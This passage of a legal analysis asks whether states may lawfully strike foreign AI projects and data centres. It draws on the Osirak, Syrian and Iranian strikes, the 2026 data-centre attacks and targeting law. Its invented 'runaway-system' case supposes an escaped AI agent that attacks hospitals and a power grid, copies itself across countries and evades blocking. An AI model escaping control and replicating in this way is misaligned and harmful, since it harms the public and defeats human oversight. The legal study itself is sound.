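On 7 June 1981 Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a nearly finished reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. The attack killed ten Iraqis and a French engineer. Iraq, unlike Israel, belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that members keep this promise, had found no breach.

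Israel told the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defence. It said that Iraq wanted the reactor for making atomic bombs and considered itself at war with Israel. It also argued that the reactor would contain nuclear fuel within months, and that bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This argument about timing was an early version of the last-window test.

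The Council rejected the claim. In Resolution 487 (1981) it strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. It also said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear sites to inspectors, but it imposed no sanctions. All 15 members voted in favour, including the United States, which could have vetoed the text.

The states that condemned Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq did not all have the same reason. In Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, quotes one version of the American view, which was that nothing showed Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not enough to justify force. But Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador, told the Security Council that her government objected only because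 Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Her reason leaves room for a strike after diplomacy has failed, while the version Finucane quotes does not. In the rival-project case, where the host has refused both a pause and inspectors, the acting state could try to argue that it had exhausted peaceful means, but that would not answer the objection Finucane quotes.

### The Syrian reactor, 2007

On the night of 5 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in the Syrian desert. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush declined, because US intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Similarly, the acting state in the rival-project case can be sure that the ministry is training an AI system but much less sure what the system will be able to do.

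Syria complained to the United Nations that Israel had violated its airspace, but denied building a reactor. Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018, and never sent the Security Council a letter claiming self-defence. The Council condemned nobody, and very few other governments protested. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

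This silence is weak evidence that governments had changed their minds since 1981. The International Law Commission said in 2018 that a failure to react can show that states accept a practice as law, but only if they were able to react and the circumstances called for it. For more than ten years Israel made no legal claim that other states could accept or reject, and Syria would not admit what Israel had destroyed. The episode suggests that a government can get away with destroying an isolated site if neither side wants to talk about it.

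### Israel and the United States against Iran, June 2025

Israel began bombing nuclear sites, missile sites and senior officers across Iran on 13 June 2025. By 19 June the strikes had killed at least 263 civilians, according to an Iranian non-governmental organisation cited in Just Security's *Indefensible*. Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel in return. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

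In a letter to the Security Council dated 17 June, Israel relied mainly on imminence. It said that Iran had secretly sped up its nuclear weapons work, that Israel was also thwarting imminent missile and proxy attacks, and that this was "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". The wording resembles the test that Brandis set out in 2017, but he was writing about the last chance to stop an attack that an enemy is clearly committed to launching, rather than the last chance to stop an enemy from obtaining a weapon.

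Israel did offer evidence that Iran was committed to attacking it. It quoted a recent threat by Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and pointed to the hundreds of missiles that Iran had fired at it in April and October 2024. The acting state has much less evidence in the rival-project case. But the US director of national intelligence had testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and even a government that wants one may never use it.

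The United States instead claimed collective self-defence of Israel. In its letter of 27 June 2025 to the Security Council, it said that it had directed its strikes only at Iran's nuclear programme. It wrote of a "potential nuclear device" and said it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would leave one unused, but it did not use the word "imminent". A state that defends an ally has only the rights the ally has, so the American claim depended on Israel's. If Israel had struck first without a right to do so, the United States was helping the attacker.

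Iran replied that this was a doctrine of pre-emptive war with no standing in international law. It also cited Resolution 487 in a letter to the UN secretary-general, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025). The Security Council met several times and adopted nothing. Three days after the first strikes, the G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. In July the BRICS group, which includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, condemned the strikes on Iran as a violation of international law.

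### The war that began on 28 February 2026

The second round was a different kind of operation, with close to 900 strikes in the first twelve hours that killed Khamenei and much of the senior military command (Khachatryan 2026, *The Best Available Self-Defense*). Two days before it began, American and Iranian negotiators had finished talks in Geneva and agreed to continue them. A ceasefire took effect on 8 April. On 7 July Iranian forces struck three tankers, and the United States bombed Iran the same night and declared the ceasefire over.

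*Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) quotes a podcast in which Ed Carr, deputy editor of *The Economist*, counted five American reasons for the war: the nuclear programme, the missiles, the regime's violence against its own people, regime change, and a reckoning with history. Only the first two concern stopping a technology. A government that wanted to justify a single raid on one data centre would find a closer precedent in Osirak, or in the American strikes on three targets in June 2025.

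Both attackers, the United States and Israel, wrote to the Security Council on 10 March 2026. The United States called the war "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" with Iran. It invoked its own right of self-defence and the defence of Israel, and listed Iranian hostility back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. It used the word "imminence" once, to say that any judgement of the threat must take that history into account. According to the extracts in Meletis (2026), *The attack on Iran at the UN*, Israel also wrote of an ongoing armed conflict, and added that Iran's capabilities would soon have reached a stage at which Israel could no longer defend itself effectively.

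| Letter | Imminent attack | Ongoing conflict | Defence of an ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 17 June 2025 | Main ground, tied to a last chance to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons | Mentioned | No |
| United States, 27 June 2025 | Not claimed | Background to Israel's claim | Main ground |
| United States, 10 March 2026 | Mentioned once | Main ground, with its own self-defence | Yes |
| Israel, 10 March 2026, as quoted by Meletis | Yes, as a closing last chance | Yes | No |

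Six weeks later the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published a longer defence, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". This makes the war a poor precedent for the rival-project case, because the United States chose not to argue that the nuclear programme it had bombed made an attack imminent.

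Rubinstein made something like that argument in a footnote, writing that the last effective chance to defend a population against a "self-avowedly hostile" state may come before that state obtains a nuclear weapon. A lawyer for the acting state could make the same argument about an AI system. But the host state in the rival-project case has not declared any hostility and calls its project peaceful.

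### Finucane's criticism

Finucane, who helped draft such letters when he worked for the government, finds the March 2026 letter unconvincing on every ground.

His main objection is that it confuses the law of armed conflict with the rules on whether a state may use force at all. He points out that Russia and Ukraine have been in an armed conflict since 2014, yet nobody thinks this made Russia's 2022 invasion lawful. He also denies that the United States and Iran were still fighting in February 2026, since the American defence secretary had announced "the end of the 12-day war" the previous June.

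Finucane objects that the letter identifies no armed attack by Iran that would have given Israel a right to defend itself. It lists attacks by Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and other groups without explaining why they legally count as Iran's. On imminence, he quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said shortly before the war that Iran was "not enriching right now". The head of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned in March and wrote that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Omani mediators had said just before the attack that technical talks would continue the following week, which casts doubt on the claim that diplomacy was exhausted.

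He went too far in March when he wrote that Iran had made no prior armed attack on Israel, because Iran had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at the country in two barrages in 2024. In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, he replied that both barrages had followed Israeli attacks, including one that killed Iranian officials in Damascus. But retaliation for an attack that is over is not self-defence, so Israel could reasonably call the barrages armed attacks. It is harder to explain how they still gave Israel, or the United States, a right to start bombing in February 2026, more than a year later and after a ceasefire.

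### The best defence of the strikes

Geoffrey Corn of Texas Tech University and Orde Kittrie argued that Israel and Iran were already at war when Israel attacked in June 2025. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an American research centre, published a reply to them. Corn takes the same view of the 2026 strikes on Iran, according to Christians for Israel's *Are Israel and the US Permitted to Attack Targets in Iran?*. *You bet this is a war of choice*, published by JINSA, a Washington think tank that supports close military ties with Israel, also takes this view.

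The argument is that Israel and the United States gained a right of self-defence because Iran attacked Israel directly in 2024 and had for years armed and guided groups that attacked Israelis and American soldiers. The fighting has paused since then but has never ended for good, so on this view every later operation belongs to the same war. There is therefore no need to ask whether a new Iranian attack was imminent in 2026, just as nobody asked this before each battle of the Second World War.

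This argument is better than the claim of imminence because it relies on attacks that happened, not on a weapon Iran did not have. It also deals with a real problem, since an enemy that strikes, pauses to rebuild and strikes again should not regain full legal protection at every pause.

The problem is that Rubinstein takes the test for when a war ends from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which says that a conflict between states continues until hostilities have ended with some "stability and permanence". The Red Cross defines armed conflict broadly so that prisoners and civilians keep their legal protection for as long as they may need it. It takes no position on who may lawfully use force. Finucane notes that on this definition the capture of a single soldier can start an armed conflict. If an armed conflict also removed the need to justify each new use of force, that capture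 could be enough to permit a war.

Rubinstein also relies on Egan's view that a state already lawfully fighting an armed group need not show again, before each strike, that an attack is imminent. He stretches this to cover wars between states, and says the state need not reassess necessity and proportionality either. He adds that the strikes would meet both conditions anyway.

Iran could have made the same argument. If the war of June 2025 had never ended, and Iran had been defending itself in that war, it could have bombed American bases in January 2026 without any new justification. No supporter of the strikes would accept that. The American government had also described the war as over. President Trump had announced its "Official END", and the State Department had listed it among eight wars he had ended.

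None of this helps the acting state in the rival-project case, because there has been no earlier attack and so there is no conflict to continue. That state would have to argue that an attack was imminent, which Rubinstein avoided doing.

### Whether the law has loosened

Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen note in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* that most international lawyers considered the attack on Iran of 28 February illegal, while many governments reacted mildly or even supported it. More than 100 experts based in the United States called the attack a clear violation of the UN Charter in the statement *Over 100 international law experts warn* (Dannenbaum, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026). Shany and Cohen ask whether governments are returning to an old "law of self-preservation", or to the idea, dating from NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, that some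 wars are illegal but legitimate.

In the Nicaragua judgment of 1986, the International Court of Justice explained how breaches of customary law can change it. A state that breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within the rule confirms the rule, while a state that claims a new right may change the law, but only if other states share the claim in principle. In their letters of 2025 and 2026, the United States and Israel appealed to Article 51, an exception that everyone accepts. Critics mostly dispute whether the facts fitted it. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply to Shany and Cohen, adds that neither government has proposed a rule that it would let other states use.

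Israel comes closest to claiming something new in its 2025 letter, where it treats the acquisition of a weapon as the event that a state may use force to prevent. Rubinstein's footnote also suggests this reading. If other governments adopted it, the law might move towards a right to strike dangerous programmes, but their reactions so far don't show that they have.

According to Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* (2026), China and Russia requested an emergency Council meeting on 28 February over what they called an "unprovoked and reckless act of military aggression". Their objection would carry more weight if Russia were not occupying part of Ukraine. Finucane reports that Spain, and at first the United Kingdom, restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal. Those restrictions are stronger evidence of what the governments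 imposing them believed the law to be, because both are American allies and had something to lose.

On the other side, Australia's prime minister supported the strikes as a way to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. France, Germany and the United Kingdom issued a joint statement that called on Iran to negotiate and did not mention whether the strikes were lawful. In an article for the Center for International Policy, Khachatryan argues that such responses legitimise a theory under which a state may attack because it predicts that another will develop a dangerous capability. This claim is too strong, because a government can avoid the legal question without accepting the theory, and one that likes the result of a strike may still not want every state to have the right to carry one out. But he is right that the silence does harm, because future attackers have less to fear when governments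 that usually publish their legal views do not say whether an ally's war is lawful.

The Security Council's record is also a poor guide to whether the strikes were lawful. On 11 March 2026 it adopted Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's strikes on seven neighbouring countries but did not mention the attack on Iran of 28 February. Thirteen members voted for it, China and Russia abstained, and 136 states co-sponsored it, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Khachatryan attributes the omission to the American veto, not to any finding that the first strikes were lawful. The United States could condemn the 1981 raid, which it had not carried out, but it was one of the attackers in 2026.

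Resolution 2817 does show that states still take the ban on force seriously. More than two-thirds of UN members put their names to a text condemning strikes on countries that, in their view, had done nothing to deserve them, even though the state that struck them was itself under attack. In the third-state case, an acting state that bombed a data centre in a cooperative country could therefore not count on sympathy just because its own hospitals were failing.

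On this evidence, states have broken the law more often and faced milder consequences, but they have not agreed to loosen it. Khachatryan fears a slower change, in which governments keep invoking "self-defence" until it covers whatever they feel entitled to do. The records of 1981 and 2026 are consistent with that fear but cannot confirm it. Confirming it would require more governments to say openly that a state may attack a programme before anyone plans to use it.

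### How far the comparison with AI goes

The parallel between striking nuclear programmes and striking AI systems is closest on timing. Israel bombed Osirak before Iraq had loaded the reactor with fuel, and in 2025 it said its last chance to act against Iran's programme was about to pass. The ministry in the rival-project case will copy its system to dozens of sites within a day of finishing it, so the acting state's last chance is easier to identify than Israel's was.

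But the Iranian case gives reason to be cautious about such claims. Israel called June 2025 the last window of opportunity. Trump then said that the American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and less than nine months later Israel told the Council that another last window had been about to close. Both of Israel's claims could be true if the first strikes set the programme back and created a second opportunity, but outsiders had no way to check either. In Iraq, destroying the Osirak reactor did not end the danger, because Saddam Hussein's government then ran a larger and more secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War.

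The comparison is weaker on law and evidence. Iraq, Syria and Iran had all promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and the IAEA could report on whether they were keeping that promise. The day before Israel attacked in June 2025, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Such a finding does not give another state the right to use force, but it gives other governments some evidence that does not come from the attacker. No comparable treaty bars the ministry in the rival-project case from training a powerful AI system, and the host broke no promise when it refused to let inspectors in. There is also no inspectorate that can say what the system will do.

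Without inspectors, everyone else would have to trust the acting state's intelligence. The lawyer Geert-Jan Knoops thinks it is not yet possible to say whether an attack by Iran was imminent in 2026, because nobody outside the two governments knows what evidence they had. Outsiders would normally face the same problem in judging a strike on an AI project.

Civilian and military uses are also harder to tell apart in computing than in uranium enrichment. In 2025 the United States could point out that Iran was enriching uranium beyond the level needed for ordinary power stations. Computing has no comparable threshold, because the chips that train a military system can also run a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Satellite pictures of the building look the same either way.

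Finally, bombs destroy an AI project less completely than a reactor. A new reactor or enrichment plant takes years to build. An AI project is partly software, and engineers usually save copies of a half-trained system so that a fault does not force them to start again. If the ministry keeps a copy at another site and can find enough chips there, it can resume training from that copy after the strike. The acting state would then have killed some of the 300 people at the data centre and perhaps gained only a few weeks.

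## Whether a strike would be necessary and proportionate, and when a data centre may be hit

A state that uses force in self-defence must first show that an armed attack is happening or imminent, which the acting state struggles to do in all three invented cases. Even if it succeeded, an air strike would also have to be necessary and proportionate. A strike that gains only a few weeks may be unlawful as well as ineffective, because force that cannot stop an attack is hard to call necessary.

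### Whether anything short of force would work

*Defensive necessity* means that force is the only workable way to stop the attack. It differs from the plea of necessity, which can excuse a breach of international law when nobody has attacked. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice called the requirement of defensive necessity "strict and objective" and said governments have no discretion in applying it. A court would therefore judge for itself whether the acting state had needed to use force.

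*Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) lists alternatives that a state should consider before using force, such as negotiation, sanctions, police action and, against a cyberattack, cyber defences short of force. The state need not try them all if it can reasonably expect them to fail. Once an attack is under way, lawyers presume almost automatically that peaceful means are inadequate.

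This presumption makes most sense against an attacker who means to continue, since nobody expects a country to negotiate while an army crosses its border. It seems to help the acting state in the runaway-system case, because hospitals are already down, but nobody wants this attack to continue, and the host state could shut down the campus by cutting its power. The acting state therefore has to show that the host will not do so in time. It has good evidence, because the host is waiting four days for a court hearing and has refused to admit foreign engineers. Force must remain necessary throughout an operation, so if the host changed its mind an hour before the raid and sent someone to the substation, the aircraft would have to turn back.

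The acting state must also consider what it can do at home. It could disconnect its grid controls from outside networks, run substations by hand, or order internet providers to block all traffic from the campus. The state could argue that a block on the campus's addresses would miss traffic the agent routes through machines in other countries. It would have a weaker argument if it said that blocking is useless because the agent has left copies inside the grid's own computers, since bombing the campus would not stop those copies either.

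In the rival-project case, the acting state has 72 hours to disconnect or harden its nuclear command networks. The host has refused to pause its project, but the acting state has not yet offered to stop its own similar project in return, with inspectors at both sites. Roscini quotes the scholar Chris O'Meara's point that the more time a threatened state has before an expected attack, the more pressure it is under to seek a peaceful solution. Seventy-two hours is enough time to make the offer, though it is short for negotiating a treaty.

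### No more force than stopping the attack requires

Lawyers have understood proportionality in self-defence in two ways. The first compares the defender's force with the attacker's. In the Oil Platforms case, the Court held that the United States had acted disproportionately when it destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft after a mine damaged one American warship and killed nobody. The second, which Roscini and most scholars prefer, compares the defender's force with the force needed to stop the attack. A small attack may be hard to stop, so a defender limited to matching it might have no effective defence.

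On the second reading, the 14 deaths in the runaway-system case do not limit how many people a lawful operation may kill. They still matter as evidence, because a raid that killed 400 people would suggest that the acting state wanted to punish someone. Roscini also considers how long the operation lasts, where it takes place, what it targets, which weapons it uses, and how much it harms civilians, other states and the environment.

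A state defending itself against a private attacker may not strike the host state's own infrastructure unless the attacker also uses it or the host is responsible for the attack. The acting state could therefore not bomb a power station on the other side of the country to make the government act faster. The case is less clear for a substation that supplies only the campus, since the agent depends on it. The operation has to end once the agent has stopped. The right of self-defence would not cover a second raid to ruin the company or keep the host from developing AI.

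Proportionality also affects the choice between hacking and bombing. If a remote shutdown would work, the acting state may not bomb. Suppose it has 18 hours left, its hackers need six hours and have a 60 per cent chance of success, and its air force can reach the campus in two hours. It should let the hackers try first and keep the aircraft ready. Protecting a secret way into foreign networks is hardly a legal reason to kill people instead, though an intelligence agency may reasonably object to revealing one that took years to build.

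In the rival-project case, there is no attack to measure the response against. Roscini says that a state acting before an attack needs a reasonable expectation of the attack's form and effects, and that speculation is not enough. The acting state's analysts disagree about whether the finished system will be dangerous. None of them can describe the attack they want to prevent, so they cannot say how much force would be enough to stop it.

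### Copies elsewhere

The usual objection to bombing an AI system is that someone else has a copy of it. Legally, this objection concerns necessity, because destroying one building may achieve nothing if the same system would continue the same attack from another.

The data-centre strikes of 2026 destroyed data for good mainly where its owner had not copied it elsewhere. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Amazon said in September it could not restore access to data that customers had kept only at two of the sites. Most customers, however, had resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies. After Ukrainian drones shut down a data centre of the Russian technology company Yandex on 8 October, the company moved its workloads to other sites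 within a day, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*.

Chips are much harder to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that Yandex's supercomputers use American-designed Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily buy again. Training a large system takes many more chips than running a finished copy. In the rival-project case, a strike could therefore delay the ministry for months, even if every file survived, as long as it had no second data centre of similar size. The runaway agent needs only ordinary servers. An air strike therefore works best against a project that has not attacked anyone, where the acting state's claim of self-defence is weakest, and worst against a system that has already escaped.

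Necessity does not require certain or complete success. A navy may shoot at ten incoming missiles even if it expects to miss some. If the machines on the campus do most of the agent's work, destroying them might slow the attack enough for engineers to save the grid, which would be a defensive gain. The acting state would need evidence of this. Missing some targets also matters more with software than with missiles, because a surviving copy can make more copies. If the agent runs at ten sites and each strike has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying every copy is about 35 per cent.

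In the third-state case, bombing only the campus would leave the copies in the commercial data centre active, and bombing both sites would mean using force against a government that is helping. The acting state has no right to carry out the second strike, so it cannot rely on that strike to justify the first.

States can also create this problem on purpose. Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford. A ministry that feared an attack on its AI project could keep copies in several friendly countries, and an attacker would then have to violate the territory of each to destroy them all.

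### Decisions made in minutes

A fast cyberattack might leave no time for ministers to meet, which raises the question of whether AI could decide that force was necessary and proportionate. Roscini thinks AI could help by estimating whether milder measures would work and how much damage a response would do, but he is much more doubtful about letting it decide.

One of his reasons is outdated. He relies on a 2019 Red Cross report to argue that AI systems cannot understand concepts and can make only basic associations, but current models can discuss at length whether a use of force is reasonable. Their judgement may still be unreliable, and his other reasons are stronger.

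Relatively few armed attacks have occurred since 1945, and their circumstances differ so much that an early-warning system has little comparable data to learn from. It might mistake unusual activity in a rival's network for the start of an attack. An enemy, or a third party that wanted a war, could mislead it by making traffic appear to come from another country. A human who must approve the system's recommendation may have no time to check it and may become what one account of Israeli targeting called "a rubber stamp". Roscini adds that a bare 90 per cent estimate that an attack is coming would not be enough, because the system's output must at least include the grounds for the estimate.

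*Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) mentions reports that AI-assisted systems helped US forces find and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. A single officer approving all of them would have had less than a minute and a half for each, which is too little time to check who else used a building.

None of the three invented cases requires such haste. In the runaway-system case, the attack moves at machine speed, but the acting state has 18 hours to decide about an air strike. An automated system could reasonably block traffic or disconnect a hospital in seconds, because a mistake would do limited harm and engineers could undo the action. The argument for speed is strong for defences at home, but it does not apply to bombing another country. Roscini would have a human remain able to stop the operation if a milder option appeared or the Security Council took effective measures.

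### One strike can start an armed conflict

An attack by one state on another's territory normally starts an international armed conflict, even if neither declares war, and the law of armed conflict then applies. Even a state with a strong claim of self-defence may not attack anything that this law protects. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026 started a conflict with each.

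An air strike on the campus would probably start such a conflict, even if the acting state has no quarrel with the host's army. Some lawyers disagree that it would if the state targets only private attackers. The law is also less clear on purely remote operations. CCDCOE's *Military objectives* notes disagreement over which cyber operations count as "attacks" under this law, especially when hackers only manipulate data. Many of the restrictions on choosing targets do not apply to operations that are not attacks.

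The law divides all objects into military objectives, which a party to the conflict may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. A building is a military objective if it passes both parts of a test:

1. Through its nature, location, purpose or use, it must "make an effective contribution to military action".
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

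Schmitt (2026), in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, stresses that civilian infrastructure must meet both conditions. For a data centre, "use" means what it does now and "purpose" means what somebody intends it to do later. The Just Security analysis of the Amazon strikes gives storing military intelligence and running military AI as examples of an effective contribution. Storing personnel records for park rangers would not count. A data centre that once trained a military system does not qualify on that ground if the armed forces no longer use the centre and do not plan to.

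The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy at West Point, takes a wider view of purpose. It argues that a data centre may be a military objective before any army uses it, if a contract for military use of its equipment or the special capabilities of its servers indicate that the enemy intends to use it. The Just Security analysis warns that a company's contract with an army does not make each of the company's buildings a target. The two views are compatible if the contract covers the particular machines, but targeting servers because of their capabilities is riskier, because the chips that suit a battlefield simulation also suit a weather forecast. On a loose reading, almost every large AI data centre would become a target when war began.

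On either view, the ministry's data centre in the rival-project case is probably a military objective, provided that a conflict exists and the ministry means to use the system for military operations. If the project is peaceful research, the ministry's ownership of the data centre should not be enough to make it a military objective. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt about a building's status must treat it as civilian.

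Copies also complicate this assessment, because they reduce what an attacker gains from a strike. Alcala and Nasu, writing for the Lieber Institute, think that destroying a server may offer no definite advantage if the same information exists elsewhere. The Just Security analysis says the advantage remains definite but becomes small, so it justifies less civilian harm. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that an attacker must assess the advantage as if the backups did not exist. The Just Security approach fits the law best. UNIDIR's approach would oddly let an attacker count an advantage it knew it would not get, while Alcala and Nasu's could protect a command centre merely because the army had a spare.

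### Civilian harm and precautions

Even a strike on a military objective is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" anticipated. This rule applies to each attack separately, whereas proportionality in self-defence concerns the whole operation and its defensive purpose, so a raid can satisfy one requirement and fail the other.

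Most of the 300 people at the ministry's site are probably civilians, even if the ministry employs them, so an attacker must count their expected deaths. It must also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as the death of a patient in the town when a ventilator loses power. Inconvenience does not count, and lawyers disagree about whether a system that merely stops working does. If the ministry has copies and spare chips, the attacker would be weighing the deaths of a large part of the workforce against a delay of a few weeks, and the strike would be very hard to defend.

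Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat such a building as one military objective if an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. In their view, the attacker does not have to count the destruction of the civilian servers inside as civilian harm, but must still count harm to people and other buildings nearby. The Red Cross would count the civilian servers too. Under either approach, moving a small military program into a shared data centre can expose thousands of unrelated customers to attack.

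Both sides must also take precautions. The attacker must do what is feasible to reduce civilian harm, for example by striking at night, hitting only one hall or using hackers instead of bombs. In the rival-project case, it could cut the line between the gas plant and the data centre and leave the plant running for the town. The defender must separate its civilians from military targets where it can, but the attacker must still take precautions if the defender fails to do so. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that where states put data centres in peacetime, and how they protect them, may determine the later risk to civilians. South Korea keeps its defence data in a dedicated centre, so that an attack on it need not affect civilian services.

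### The strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and started fires. A strike soon damaged a third in Bahrain, apparently when a drone hit nearby. Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and the fire-suppression systems had caused water damage. People in the Emirates could not use banking and food-delivery apps. Eleven days later, the Emirati sites were still not working normally. According to Georgia Tech, Iranian state media threatened a dozen American companies by name on 31 March, and a drone reportedly hit another Amazon site in Bahrain the next day. The digital rights group SMEX reports further damage to Amazon's sites in Bahrain in March and April.

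Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had struck "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. This explanation weakens Iran's legal case, because an attacker must identify a military objective before attacking. The Just Security analysis found no public evidence that any army was using the three sites. The United States generally requires its military data to stay on American soil or on its own bases, though a data centre near the fighting could help run AI quickly.

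The analysis concludes that Iran's strikes were unlawful attacks on civilian objects if no army was using the sites or was almost certain to use them. If an army was using them, the strikes' legality depends on what Iran knew and how much civilian harm it expected, and there is too little public information to settle either question. Luke Moffett and Alannah Travers go further in Opinio Juris and call the strikes likely war crimes. They argue that a strike might be indiscriminate even if the sites held military data, because a bomb cannot hit only one customer's servers.

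The first conclusion is persuasive on the public evidence, though a war crime also depends on what the attackers knew and intended. The second argument goes too far if it covers every shared building, because attackers may generally hit a building that an army is using, provided the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The argument is stronger when attackers could use a more selective method, such as a cyber operation against particular servers, but choose a bomb.

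### Russia and Ukraine

In the autumn of 2026, Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres. Russia struck first and called its attacks a "forced digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). Ukrainian drones then hit three of Yandex's six data centres in less than a week. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the first strike, overnight on 7–8 October, started a fire at Sasovo, where Yandex reportedly keeps two of its three AI supercomputers. The second damaged part of a site in Kaluga on 9 October, and the third shut down a site in Vladimir that weekend. Yandex said nobody at Kaluga was hurt, and Russian state media reported no injuries at Sasovo. Ukraine also hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

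After the first strike, Yandex's network connectivity fell to about 70 per cent of normal. DIESL reports that the outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors, and that organisations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova also use Yandex's email and other internet services. Repairs will reportedly take months, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*. The glucose monitors matter most legally, because a diabetic who misses a dangerous reading can die. An attacker who could foresee this had to take it into account.

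President Zelensky justified the attacks by saying "We always respond in kind" (Hyatt 2026, *'We always respond in kind'*). Retaliation is not part of the test for a military objective. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres did not make Yandex's data centres lawful targets. Russia's talk of a digital detox does not establish a military objective either, because it describes an effect on the public and identifies no military use.

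Either government might still have a good case on facts that it has not published. If the Russian army used the Sasovo supercomputers to process drone footage, the site was probably a military objective. The Sberbank site was unfinished, so Ukraine would have to show that Russia intended it for military use. A general setback to Russian AI, which the Euronews headline *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) suggests, would not be enough to make either site a military objective, because a country's AI industry may make it richer and stronger without contributing to any military operation. Milanovic and Schmitt's *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (2026) examines the two governments' justifications and identifies four major legal questions in them.

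These strikes show how vulnerable data centres are, but they are poor precedents for disabling a dangerous AI system. Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, and none of them said that the data centres held an AI system that was about to cause a disaster.

### A dangerous system in a civilian building

Suppose a court in the runaway-system case accepts the acting state's claims that the agent has committed an armed attack, that the host state is unwilling to stop it, and that only an air strike would save the grid. The acting state then has a right to use force, but only against a lawful target. The campus is a commercial data centre where thousands of businesses keep their data. No army uses it, and no armed group controls the agent. The campus is dangerous, but that does not make it a lawful target, because the legal test is whether it contributes to military action and whether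 attacking it would give a military advantage.

Roscini writes that self-defence may exceptionally permit an attack on a civilian object if that is essential to stopping an armed attack, but the law of armed conflict never does. A strike has to satisfy both bodies of law, so the stricter rule prevails. His example is businesses that finance an aggressor's war, but the point applies equally to a data centre with an escaped AI system inside. The result is awkward because the air strike may itself start the armed conflict that makes the prohibition apply.

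The acting state's best reply is that the agent's attack is itself military action, and that the machines running the agent contribute to it. A court that had already called the agent's conduct an armed attack might find it strange to deny this. But the rules on targets assume that people in armed forces or organised groups are doing the fighting. A judge could accept that hospitals had suffered harm on the scale of an armed attack without accepting that a program was an enemy force. No court or government appears to have decided this question.

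If a state denied that there was an armed conflict, it would have to meet the stricter rules of peacetime, including human rights law, which sharply limits when officials may kill. A raid likely to kill engineers who threaten nobody would be at least as hard to justify under those rules as under the law of armed conflict.

Deleting the agent remotely would be easier to justify legally than bombing the campus. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* examines whether computer data counts as an "object" under the law of armed conflict. If it does not, hackers who erased the agent and damaged nothing else would not have attacked a civilian object. If it does, the acting state would again have to argue that the agent's code is a military objective. Cutting the campus's cable would do less harm than bombing, but the cable is a civilian object too.

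In the third-state case, the commercial data centre runs emergency calls and card payments and has no military role, so bombing it would almost certainly be unlawful. Remotely freezing all its computers might also count as an attack, because it would foreseeably cause deaths. Deleting only the copies of the agent would avoid this, but the technicians need two days to find them.

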